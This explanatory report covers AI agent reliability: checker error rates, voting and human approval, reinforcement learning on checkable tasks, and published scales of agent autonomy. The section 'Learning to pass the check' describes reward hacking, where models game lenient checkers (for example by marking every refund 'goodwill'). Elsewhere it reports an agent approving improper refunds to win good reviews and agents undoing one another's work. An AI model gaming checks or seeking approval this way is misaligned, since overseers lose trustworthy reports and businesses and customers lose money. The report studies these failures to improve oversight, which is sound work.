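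| Checker | False-pass rate | Limit for a 90% worker | Limit for a 50% worker | Limit for a 20% worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The refund checker above | 10% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 71.4% |
| Basic tests of GPT-4o's programs | 31% | 96.7% | 76.3% | 44.6% |
| A model judging mathematics answers | 51% | 94.7% | 66.4% | 33.0% |

The limits would be lower if the checker made more mistakes on the hardest cases, which also need the most retries. The false-pass rate can also change when a company upgrades its agent. The same basic tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A checker therefore needs retesting whenever the model changes.

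This doesn't make weak models safer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote them, because weaker models write many more wrong programs. They also calculated the best number of attempts when accepting a faulty program does harm. It was often below ten, even when attempts were free, and could be zero for a weak model if a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good.

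Adding more judges has the same weakness as adding more voters. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong mathematics answers got past at least six of eight model judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the false-pass rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on graduate-level science questions, the extra judgements reduced false passes by a quarter and improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

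A checker can also reject good work. One coding agent in the same analysis fixed 32.5% of the bugs in a standard test on its first attempt. When a second model reviewed the changes and blocked some of them, the share fixed fell to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after a correct fix was blocked.

How strict a checker should be therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to calculate how many approvals to require when accepting bad work and rejecting good work are not equally harmful. A retailer might let one model approve a draft reply but require several to agree before it makes a large payment. Some designers already use strict rules. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a single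 vote to reject sends a simulation job back for revision before it runs.

### Undoing, abstaining and asking a person

Retrying is safe only if the failed attempt changed nothing. If a refund request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. Developers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores duplicates. A coding agent can work on a copy of the program and merge its changes only after they pass the tests. If an action can't be reversed, the best protection is to do it last, after every check.

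An agent can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Self-reported confidence is a poor guide to when that is. In the Princeton reliability study, most models' confidence on airline tasks separated successes from failures no better than chance. Disagreement between repeated attempts is an alternative signal. If three independent attempts at a yes-or-no decision each have a 90% chance of being right, all three agree in 73% of cases, and the shared answer is right in 99.9% of those. The company can process the cases where all three agree automatically and send the other 27% to an employee.

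Shared mistakes also make agreement a weaker signal. At a correlation of 0.5, the three attempts agree in 86.5% of cases and are right in 95.5% of those, so about one automatic decision in 22 is wrong. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9% of those 319.

AWS recommends using an action's risk and reversibility, rather than the agent's confidence, to decide when to involve a person. Low-risk actions go ahead automatically, others trigger a notification, and the most consequential wait for approval. This limits the damage when the agent is confident but wrong, if the person notices the mistake.

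### Where the methods run out

In open-ended work, people often disagree about what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues separate execution, which their experiment tested, from insight, which includes forming the plan. If an agent told to "keep customers happy" decides to offer discounts to everyone who complains, a system of small steps and votes can carry out that plan perfectly and still lose the company money. Voting on the plan is also difficult, because two good plans rarely match word for word. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests a partial answer, in which another agent compares several long runs and gives more weight to what the tools returned than to how many runs reached the same conclusion. That helps with disputed facts, but tool results can't settle the right trade-off between a customer's happiness and the company's profit.

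A checker that is no better than the worker may miss the same errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a system for research in economic theory, acknowledges that a flawed step in a proof would go undetected if the model proposing it and the model checking it both classified it as correct.

False passes also do more damage when good results are rare. If 1% of an agent's research ideas are sound and new, and a checker accepts all of these and 10% of the rest, only about 9% of the accepted ideas are good. For 90% of them to be good, the false-pass rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery by AI, adds that the system may repeat and reinforce accepted errors, because they can influence the next round of ideas.

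Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether models are getting better at checking such work. In the *TASTE* test of research proposals, newer models agreed with experts no more often than chance. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations did better, but the agents made poor use of their criticisms, so even fairly good checking didn't lead to good research. Retries help only if the worker can sometimes produce a good result.

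Slow feedback also makes retrying and undoing harder. A retailer may learn only after several months that its agent's discounts have taught customers to complain, and it can't rerun those months with a different policy. The retailer can still apply these methods to the bounded tasks within the job. A program can check the amount of every refund, and a person can approve any change to the discount policy, even if nobody can yet check whether the policy is good.

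## Should capability be built up from well-specified problems?

Voting and checking make better use of an agent but don't improve it. Developers can also train the agent to make fewer mistakes, and they must then choose which tasks it practises. A common plan is to start with well-specified problems, such as programming exercises with tests, and move towards open-ended ones.

Supporters of starting with well-specified problems make four claims. Clear tasks are good for training because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. They also expose mistakes, such as a refund of the wrong amount, early. Skills practised on clear tasks, such as keeping track of requirements, should be useful on unclear ones. A good record on low-stakes work also gives a company some reason to trust an agent before the stakes rise.

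Few people doubt that clear tasks are useful for training and for finding mistakes. The dispute is mainly about whether the skills carry over.

### How training on checkable tasks works

In each round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a task, and a program scores each one, often with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts.

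One common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the formula:

*A*_j = (*R*_j − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

Here *R*_j is the score of attempt *j*, and *A*_j determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages the behaviour in that attempt. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A*_j is about +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight attempts fail, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing, so an agent that always fails to organise a wedding can't learn to do it this way.

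There is good reason to start with easier tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in five simulated environments, including a shopping site and a household. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones beat the reverse order in nine of the ten combinations of model and environment. But easy-to-hard training was the best of the five training schedules in only five combinations, and sometimes training on hard tasks alone worked better. Skills carried over well within the same environment. For example, training on easy shopping tasks alone raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

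When no program can score the answers, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which ones people would prefer. The reward model then provides the scores.

### Why automation may follow what can be checked

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in *Verifiability* (2025) that the order in which AI automates tasks depends largely on whether anyone can check the results. Conventional software automated tasks that people could specify, whereas AI automates those they can verify. To practise a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each. If it can't practise, it must rely on imitation or on skills learned elsewhere.

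*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, a program can check a solution within seconds, the program can check many solutions at once, its scores closely match real quality, and it can rank solutions from better to worse. Handling refunds under $200 has most of these properties if the policy is clear, while "keeping customers happy" has none of them.

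Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But researchers seldom build benchmarks that are hard to check, as Wei notes, so progress on hard-to-check work could go unrecorded. The law is more convincing as an account of how training works than as a finding from benchmark scores.

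People can also make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. This is slow work, but once it's done, a program can check any number of solutions. A checkable problem can be worth solving even if the skills don't transfer to other tasks. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, searches for the best solution to one mathematical or engineering problem at a time.

### Nova Act, from single commands to workflows

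Amazon followed this plan with Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser. When Amazon released a preview in March 2025, it acknowledged that agents given high-level goals still needed constant supervision. The best models completed only 30% to 60% of high-level browser tasks. Amazon therefore had developers split a job into small commands, such as "search" or "check out", with ordinary code and tests in between. It focused on parts of web pages that other models handled badly, such as date pickers and drop-down menus, and reported scores above 90% on its own tests.

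Amazon's AI agent, Nova Act, became a commercial service in December 2025. The company's *Building AI agents that actually work* describes how the agent learns by trial and error in "RL gyms", simulated versions of customer databases, travel sites and other business tools. Amazon says customers achieve 90% reliability on workflows such as updating a customer's record.

Errors compound, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of individual commands would complete only about 35% of ten-command workflows if failures were independent. Amazon's move from 90% on single skills to 90% on whole workflows could therefore be a large improvement. But the 90% is Amazon's own figure, and the announcement gives no sample size or definition of failure.

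Reliability of 90% is also a modest standard for unsupervised work. One customer, Sola Systems, uses Nova Act in processes that run hundreds of thousands of times a month. At 90% reliability, every 100,000 runs would include 10,000 failures that a person or another system would have to catch.

Amazon's ambitions go much further. Its preview described a "dream" of agents that could organise a wedding or handle complex IT work, and the company now talks about agents that work like teammates towards high-level goals. An engineer quoted by Amazon says the agents practise in thousands of simulated environments and that skills from one carry over to others. Amazon supports this with examples, such as early versions that succeeded at web games without having practised any, but not with measurements.

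So far, the customers' examples are mostly routine. One becomes less open-ended with use. Amazon's satellite internet business has the agent work through a website test once, then replays the recorded steps as a fixed program, which is three times faster. In most of the examples, a person has already decided what the agent should do, whereas a couple planning a wedding may not know which commands they need.

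### The Bun port, a large problem with a clear answer

A well-specified problem can still be very large. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that running the model cost about $165,000. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

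The old program defined correct behaviour. Bun's tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, so the team could run the same tests on both versions. The Linux tests numbered about 60,000 and contained 1.4 million checks. Willison considers these shared tests a crucial reason agents could automate so much of the work.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it for bugs, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Agents then fixed errors until every test passed on all six platforms, without skipping or deleting any tests.

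Sumner made the open-ended decisions, including whether to leave Zig, which language to use and whether to translate everything at once. Sumner also spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, the agents began undoing one another's work with version-control commands, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands.

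The port passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, Rust removed a necessary action from the public version because it was inside a development-only check. In another, a temporary value cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison found signs of the new version in his own installation.

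The port shows that agents can handle a very large amount of work if they can check each part against a clear standard. It is much weaker evidence that they could design a better program than Bun, because they would have no old version to check it against.

### The first-step fallacy

People have warned against building up from simple problems since the early decades of AI. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, argued in 1960 that high-quality automatic translation was out of reach because it required general knowledge of the world. His example was "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A reader knows the box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

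In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus describes the first-step fallacy as the assumption that early successes lie on a continuous path to the final goal, so that any improvement counts as progress. He credited Bar-Hillel with the idea. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

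Dreyfus's main target was the "micro-world", a simplified domain in which MIT researchers tested programs around 1970. In the best-known example, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU discussed and moved blocks on a simulated table. Researchers hoped to build larger worlds from these. Dreyfus objected that the designers of a micro-world have removed the background knowledge people use to make sense of everyday situations, so it isn't a small piece of everyday life. Combining many micro-worlds wouldn't put that knowledge back.

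Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also wanted to build up capability gradually, but with a complete system working in the real world at every stage. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that researchers who simplify a problem in advance do the hardest part themselves, by deciding what matters. His criticism could also apply to Sumner's translation rules and to developers who divide a job into commands for Nova Act.

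The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence as a common fallacy in AI, and identifies common sense as the recurring obstacle. Amazon's description of Nova Act as "the first step in our vision" is the kind of language she criticizes.

None of these arguments proves that a particular step leads nowhere. Early aeroplanes helped engineers build later ones, even though climbing a tree doesn't help anyone reach the moon. The objection does mean that success on a narrow task isn't enough to establish progress on a broad one, so researchers have to measure the broad task too.

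### Starting broad and becoming dependable

Defenders of current methods can reply that language models reverse the old order by starting with broad knowledge. SHRDLU knew about blocks and almost nothing else, but a language model first learns from an enormous amount of text on nearly every subject, and only later practises on checkable tasks. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy as calling this first phase the "substrate", with reinforcement learning "bolting on top". On this view, well-specified exercises make a model more dependable at using what it already knows, and don't have to create general understanding.

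*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) supports this account. It describes a Kimi model that was trained on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts and tested on six other benchmarks. The paper compares runs from before and after training on tasks that only the trained model solved. On these tasks, the original model had lost track of requirements, tested its work too narrowly, broken things that already worked, or relied on weak evidence that it had succeeded. It already had most of the necessary knowledge, and the paper concludes that training taught it "a way of finishing work". Because the comparison leaves out tasks that only the original model solved, it can't show what training made worse.

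Broad knowledge doesn't guarantee common sense either. In the same 2026 interview, Karpathy complained that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a 100,000-line program, yet recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away. Bar-Hillel's example required much the same kind of everyday knowledge.

### Does practice on mathematics improve conversation?

Early experiments gave conflicting answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests that needed little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, from 45.7 to 53.2. About 60% of the gain came from one test. Training the model to imitate worked solutions instead lowered the average to 29.0 or less. The training method therefore mattered as well as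 the subject, but even these non-mathematical tests had set answers.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason before answering everyday requests, using scores from a reward model. On chat and creative writing, these models beat publicly available models trained on mathematics by 10 to 25 points on average. The public models had different training histories, so mathematics may not explain the whole gap.

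In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started every training run from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used the same algorithm and number of prompts, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the score. The conversation tests measure how often another AI model rates the trained model's answers above a reference model's.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
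|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, scored by a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics with a checker, then chat with a reward model | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, still didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although the model was never given a correct answer.

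The last row of the table shows the run that started with well-specified problems. It had the best mathematics score and did slightly better on Arena-Hard than the run trained on chat alone, but it scored 12 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 despite twice as much training. In this experiment, starting with mathematics had some benefits but wasn't necessary for good conversation, and may have limited it.

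A reward model and an AI judge may share biases that people don't have, which could exaggerate the advantage of chat training. With a different judge, the scores on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 8.9 for mathematics and 21.9 for chat, but the order stayed the same. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies from small models, so their results don't show how an agent would handle a customer's account over several months.

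### Do agents' skills carry over to new settings?

Agents trained in a single environment carry little of that skill over to others. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, training raised scores by 15 to 79 points in the training environment but changed the average across the other four by −3 to +7 points. One model's score on the shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it trained in a simple grid world. Training across a mixture of environments gave better overall results.

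Liu and colleagues, at Meta, found that as training improved scores in a familiar environment, scores in unfamiliar ones fell. Realism wasn't the main influence on transfer. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared a model for a simulated science laboratory better than a more realistic household environment did. Environments helped more if they contained a lot of information and required longer plans. Adding irrelevant details to an environment also improved transfer. This last result partly supports Brooks, since the details that designers usually remove were useful practice, but the Sokoban result suggests that a simple puzzle can also teach something general.

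Larger models may transfer skills more easily. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a 122-billion-parameter model improved on a test of repairing software after training on 363 office tasks, such as work with documents and spreadsheets. None of the tasks involved software engineering. The paper hypothesizes that long office tasks taught the model to keep the overall goal in view and to check its work.

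Amazon's claim that skills transfer between its thousands of environments is therefore plausible, even though the single-environment results look poor. There is little independent evidence, because most open research trains agents in a single domain and reports only the gains there, according to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). The agent experiments also used tasks with defined goals for both training and testing, so they show that an agent can carry good working habits from one bounded task to another, but not that it can learn to work out a goal that nobody has fully stated.

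Developers can also try to make open-ended tasks checkable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turned open-ended prompts into multiple-choice questions. For a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, training on these questions beat training with a reward model by 1.75 to 3.29 points on average. The gain was only 0.5 points for a model without reasoning training. The method helps a model recognise a good answer, but someone still has to supply the options.

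### Learning to pass the check

Training on checkable tasks can also encourage reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models that were supposed to find a general rule behind a set of examples but often listed the correct label for each example instead, and the checker accepted the list. As such answers become more common, a model's average reward can rise while its performance on the real task falls.

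In GRPO, if one of eight attempts solves the task, another passes the checker with a trick and the other six fail, the first two both get an advantage of +1.73 and are reinforced equally. If the trick is easier than the task, it will appear in more attempts and be reinforced more overall. The checker's false-pass rate can therefore grow during training, whereas the mix of mistakes stays the same when a checker only filters the work of a finished agent.

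*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that even in programming, a checker may reward code that doesn't work, either because it runs only the tests that the model can see or because it accepts printed output as proof of success. The paper recommends testing the checker with unusual inputs before training begins.

Researchers disagree about how serious these flaws are. Some have found that training tolerates a checker that is wrong up to 20% of the time, while others have found that training amplifies even a trace of reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests that these findings differ because a flaw does more damage when the same trick works on many tasks. In its experiments, two repairs removed the same number of errors from a checker, yet the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy.

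Suppose a refund agent trains with a checker that accepts a random 5% of bad refunds. These errors follow no pattern that the agent could learn to exploit. If the checker instead accepts any refund marked "goodwill", the agent can learn to mark every refund that way, even if the two checkers initially make the same number of mistakes.

Lenient checkers seem especially risky. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks whose rules a program could apply exactly, and weakened the checker in seven ways. One lenient checker reduced the true reward in every repeat, and the drop was statistically significant in most. A second lenient checker, built differently, led to even more hacking.

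An agent trained on well-specified tasks may carry bad habits as well as good ones into open-ended work. *Wrong the Same Way* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that reward hacking in realistic training generalised into broader misbehaviour. Practice on well-specified tasks could therefore make an agent less trustworthy on open-ended ones unless the checks on its work are sound.

Avoiding checkable tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a reward model is also an imperfect check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. It describes ongoing work to train a reward model that recognises expert writing.

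### Learning from supervised use

A company could instead release a general agent widely, have people supervise it and train it on what happens. Customers make vague requests and change their minds in ways that exercise designers may not anticipate. When an employee corrects a draft reply, the correction reflects a judgement about the whole response, including its tone and generosity. This approach is also closer to Brooks's demand for complete systems in the real world. Results from Yin and colleagues give it some indirect support, since practice on open-ended requests improved conversation more than practice on mathematics did.

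However, live use is an awkward source of training data. Liu and colleagues point out that it usually contains only one attempt per request, made by an earlier version of the model. GRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same request, and a retailer can't ask customers to keep repeating a complaint to produce them. Other algorithms, including the one Yin and colleagues used, can learn from one attempt per prompt by estimating what score to expect. But they still work best with new attempts from the current model, which simulations can supply far more easily than customers can.

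An agent that learns from live use can also learn to seek its supervisors' approval instead of doing the job properly. The service agent, for example, reportedly kept approving improper refunds to get good reviews. Mistakes in live use can cost customers money, whereas those in a simulation use up computing time.

The two courses can be combined. Amazon trains Nova Act in simulations but released the preview early to learn from developers. A retailer could turn audited refund claims into simulated exercises for the agent to practise on as often as necessary. Meanwhile, employees could keep approving its replies to more complicated complaints, and their corrections could help train a reward model for work that no program can check.

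## What levels of autonomy have been proposed?

A company that uses an AI agent to handle refunds must decide how closely employees will supervise it. Engineers have published scales for such decisions since the 1970s. Each level typically specifies who acts, who watches and who takes over when something goes wrong.

### From undersea vehicles to cars

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at MIT published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, a person does everything. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it tells the person about the action early enough for them to stop it, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10, the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

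The best-known scale is the J3016 standard for cars, which SAE International, an engineering association, first published in 2014. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), the standard began as a shared technical vocabulary and later expanded to cover the human roles in driving. The level names in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), such as "Conditional Driving Automation" for Level 3, still did not describe the driver's role. In September 2026, SAE replaced them with descriptions of what the driver must do (SAE, 2026).

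At Level 0, the driver does everything. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both, but at both levels the driver must supervise it continually. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, and a person must take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction. At Level 4, it still drives only under defined conditions, but nobody has to take over to keep it safe. A Level 5 car can drive itself in any conditions a person could.

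A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same journey. It describes the role the designers intended for the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. SAE stresses that J3016 is not a safety standard, so a higher level doesn't certify that a car is safer.

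### Five roles for the user

The 2025 scale by Feng and colleagues defines each level by what an agent's user does. They count whoever makes the request as the user, which in a shop could be the customer. In these examples, the user is instead the employee responsible for the case, because the retailer mainly needs to know how much its own staff do.

At L1, the user is an operator. The employee opens the complaint, decides what to check and settles the claim. The agent finds the order or summarises the refund policy when asked. It may suggest a next step but doesn't take it until the employee agrees.

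At L2, the user is a collaborator. The agent proposes a plan, such as looking up the order, requesting a photograph and calculating the refund. The employee edits the plan and divides up the work, perhaps phoning the customer while the agent checks the order. The employee can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.

At L3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and handles the case, but stops to ask the user for knowledge or preferences, such as how generous to be with a customer of ten years. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work directly.

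At L4, the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for an action, such as paying more than $200. An L3 agent would ask what settlement would be fair, whereas an L4 agent would propose $250 and ask for a yes or no. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop such approvals from becoming meaningless.

At L5, the user is an observer. The agent settles every claim and resolves obstacles by itself. The employee can only read the logs and switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest L5 may be justified in a closed simulation, or for work so complex that human corrections would make the results worse.

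An agent that only drafts replies could be at either end of this scale. It is at L1 if the employee investigates each complaint and then asks for a draft, and at L4 if it works through the whole queue and the employee only presses "send". A person approves every reply in both cases, but the L1 employee knows far more about what the reply should contain.

### Does autonomy depend on capability?

Feng and colleagues describe how one research assistant would behave at each of the five levels, given the same model, tools and request. The example is meant to show that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

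They also apply the distinction to safety tests that treat an agent completing a dangerous task without human help as the warning sign. Suppose an L5 agent can earn its own revenue, while an L4 agent fails because it needs someone to approve one step. The L4 agent would look much safer on a pass-or-fail test, but if any user can approve the step with a click, the two agents pose similar risks.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ties autonomy more closely to capability. Its six autonomy levels are no AI, AI as a tool, AI as a consultant, AI as a collaborator, AI as an expert, and AI as a fully autonomous agent. These names describe the AI's role, so a "consultant" is an AI that a person calls on, whereas in Feng's scale it is a person whom the agent calls on.

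Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy. They expect a general-purpose system at the lowest of their five performance levels to work as a consultant. Full autonomy would probably require at least the second-highest performance level, and they listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". However, they don't think people should always use the highest level available. For example, a driving instructor would still want a car that can't drive itself, even if other cars could drive themselves anywhere.

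Both groups therefore accept that a company can keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues say a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks, whereas Morris and colleagues think the higher levels may work well only if the AI also has abilities such as knowing when to ask for help.

Much of this dispute arises because the two scales define autonomy differently. Feng's levels describe how much supervision the developers designed in, while Morris's link autonomy to what a system can handle successfully. A refund agent that performs poorly would still be L5 on Feng's scale if a retailer left it completely unsupervised, though doing so would be a bad decision.

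Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy also depends on capability. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a person gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help determines the agent's level, so a better model in the same product could earn a higher one. The level could support a certificate that caps the agent's autonomy. The test is a good measure of how much help an agent needs, but not of how much freedom its developers have given it.

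Researchers also disagree about whether more autonomy must mean less human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) presents a scale on which people give up more control at every step. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that high automation and high human control can coexist. For example, a refund agent might settle thousands of claims alone while the retailer keeps the power to cap, halt and audit its payments. The retailer could then limit the total damage without controlling individual decisions.

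### Levels set by permission

Companies also need scales for deciding which agents to approve. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use separate scales for capability (C1 to C5) and permission (Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5). Each permission level has a nickname that describes the human role.

- A1, "hands on": the agent performs single tasks when a person calls it.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
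- A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out a workflow under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way to reverse it, or safeguards that limit the harm.
- A4, "mind on": people set the goal, the test of success and the limits in advance, but don't supervise individual steps. Some actions may be irreversible.
- A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions within them.

Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which sets an upper limit on its permission level. A C3 system, for example, can go no higher than A3. They then lower the permission level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to operate at A1 to A3.

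One of their examples is an assistant for oil and gas engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. The assistant can query databases and run engineering calculations, which puts it at C3, but the company allows it only to give advice, which is A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

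Although A4 covers open-ended workflows, people must still define success before the agent starts, so "Keep customers happy" would not qualify as it stands.

### Levels set by behaviour

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes five autonomy tiers for AI agents at banks and other financial firms. A T0 agent can read and suggest but not act, and a T1 agent takes single actions on command. A T2 agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action and sees exactly which record or account it will affect. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined warning sign. A T4 agent acts without approval inside limits that software enforces, and must be able to bring itself to a safe state if it fails. The draft labels a deployment U, for "unprofiled", if its limits or fallback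 are unspecified.

A deployment's tier depends on how people use the software as well as on its settings. A bank may require a person to approve every payment, but if the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3 rather than T2. Assessors would look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They could also insert wrong proposals, intercept any that reviewers approve, and count how many the reviewers catch.

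This is the opposite of the rule in J3016, under which an inattentive driver is still the driver. That rule depends only on the car's design, so a car maker can apply it before selling the car. A bank can confirm a T2 rating only after people have used the agent for some time, but the rating is much better evidence that somebody is checking the agent's work.

Reclassifying a neglected T2 deployment as T3 could still make it look safer than it is. A true T3 agent recognises when it needs help, but an agent built to have every action approved may never have learned to ask for it. If its reviewers are also inattentive, it could have no working safeguard.

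| Scale | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | A person does everything | 5: the computer acts if the person approves | The computer decides whether to act and whether to report | How person and computer divide control |
| SAE, 0–5 | The driver does everything | 3: the car drives, and a person takes over after an alert | The car drives wherever a person could | The roles the designers intended |
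| Feng and colleagues, L1–L5 | The user directs the work | L3: the agent leads and consults the user | The user can only watch or switch it off | The user's role, as designed |
| Morris and colleagues, 0–5 | No AI | 3: person and AI work as equals | The AI is fully autonomous | What capability allows and designers choose |
| Zheng and colleagues, A1–A5 | The agent does single tasks on command | A3: the agent acts under supervision | The agent decides within set policies | What the organisation authorises |
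| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, T0–T4 | The agent cannot act | T2: a person approves every material action | The agent acts alone within enforced limits | Settings, confirmed by behaviour |

A level number means little without the name of its scale. For example, a refund agent that pays claims under $200 without approval and asks an employee about unclear ones would be L4 on Feng's scale and T3 on the financial scale. It would be A3 on ExxonMobil's scale if the retailer could recover wrong payments or otherwise limit the harm, and A4 if not.

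### What a single number leaves out

Even a clearly defined autonomy level doesn't show how much damage an agent can do. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data can be less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Each profile therefore also records where the agent may work, which actions it may take and what controls apply to it. The actions fall into 12 classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to reverse.

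Software engineer Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) separates the freedom given to one agent from the number of agents a person coordinates. An employee who supervises 50 refund agents has far less time for each than one who supervises a single agent, even if every agent has the same autonomy level. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can review their work. This can go unnoticed until a serious error gets through.

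The main argument for a simple scale is that people will use it. Zheng and colleagues want lawyers, risk staff and engineers to reach the same answer, and they warn that people may ignore a framework that is too complicated. The financial profiles are more demanding, with 52 candidate uses and 55 named controls. A retailer with a single agent could probably manage with a short scale and separate notes on reversibility and the number of cases per employee.

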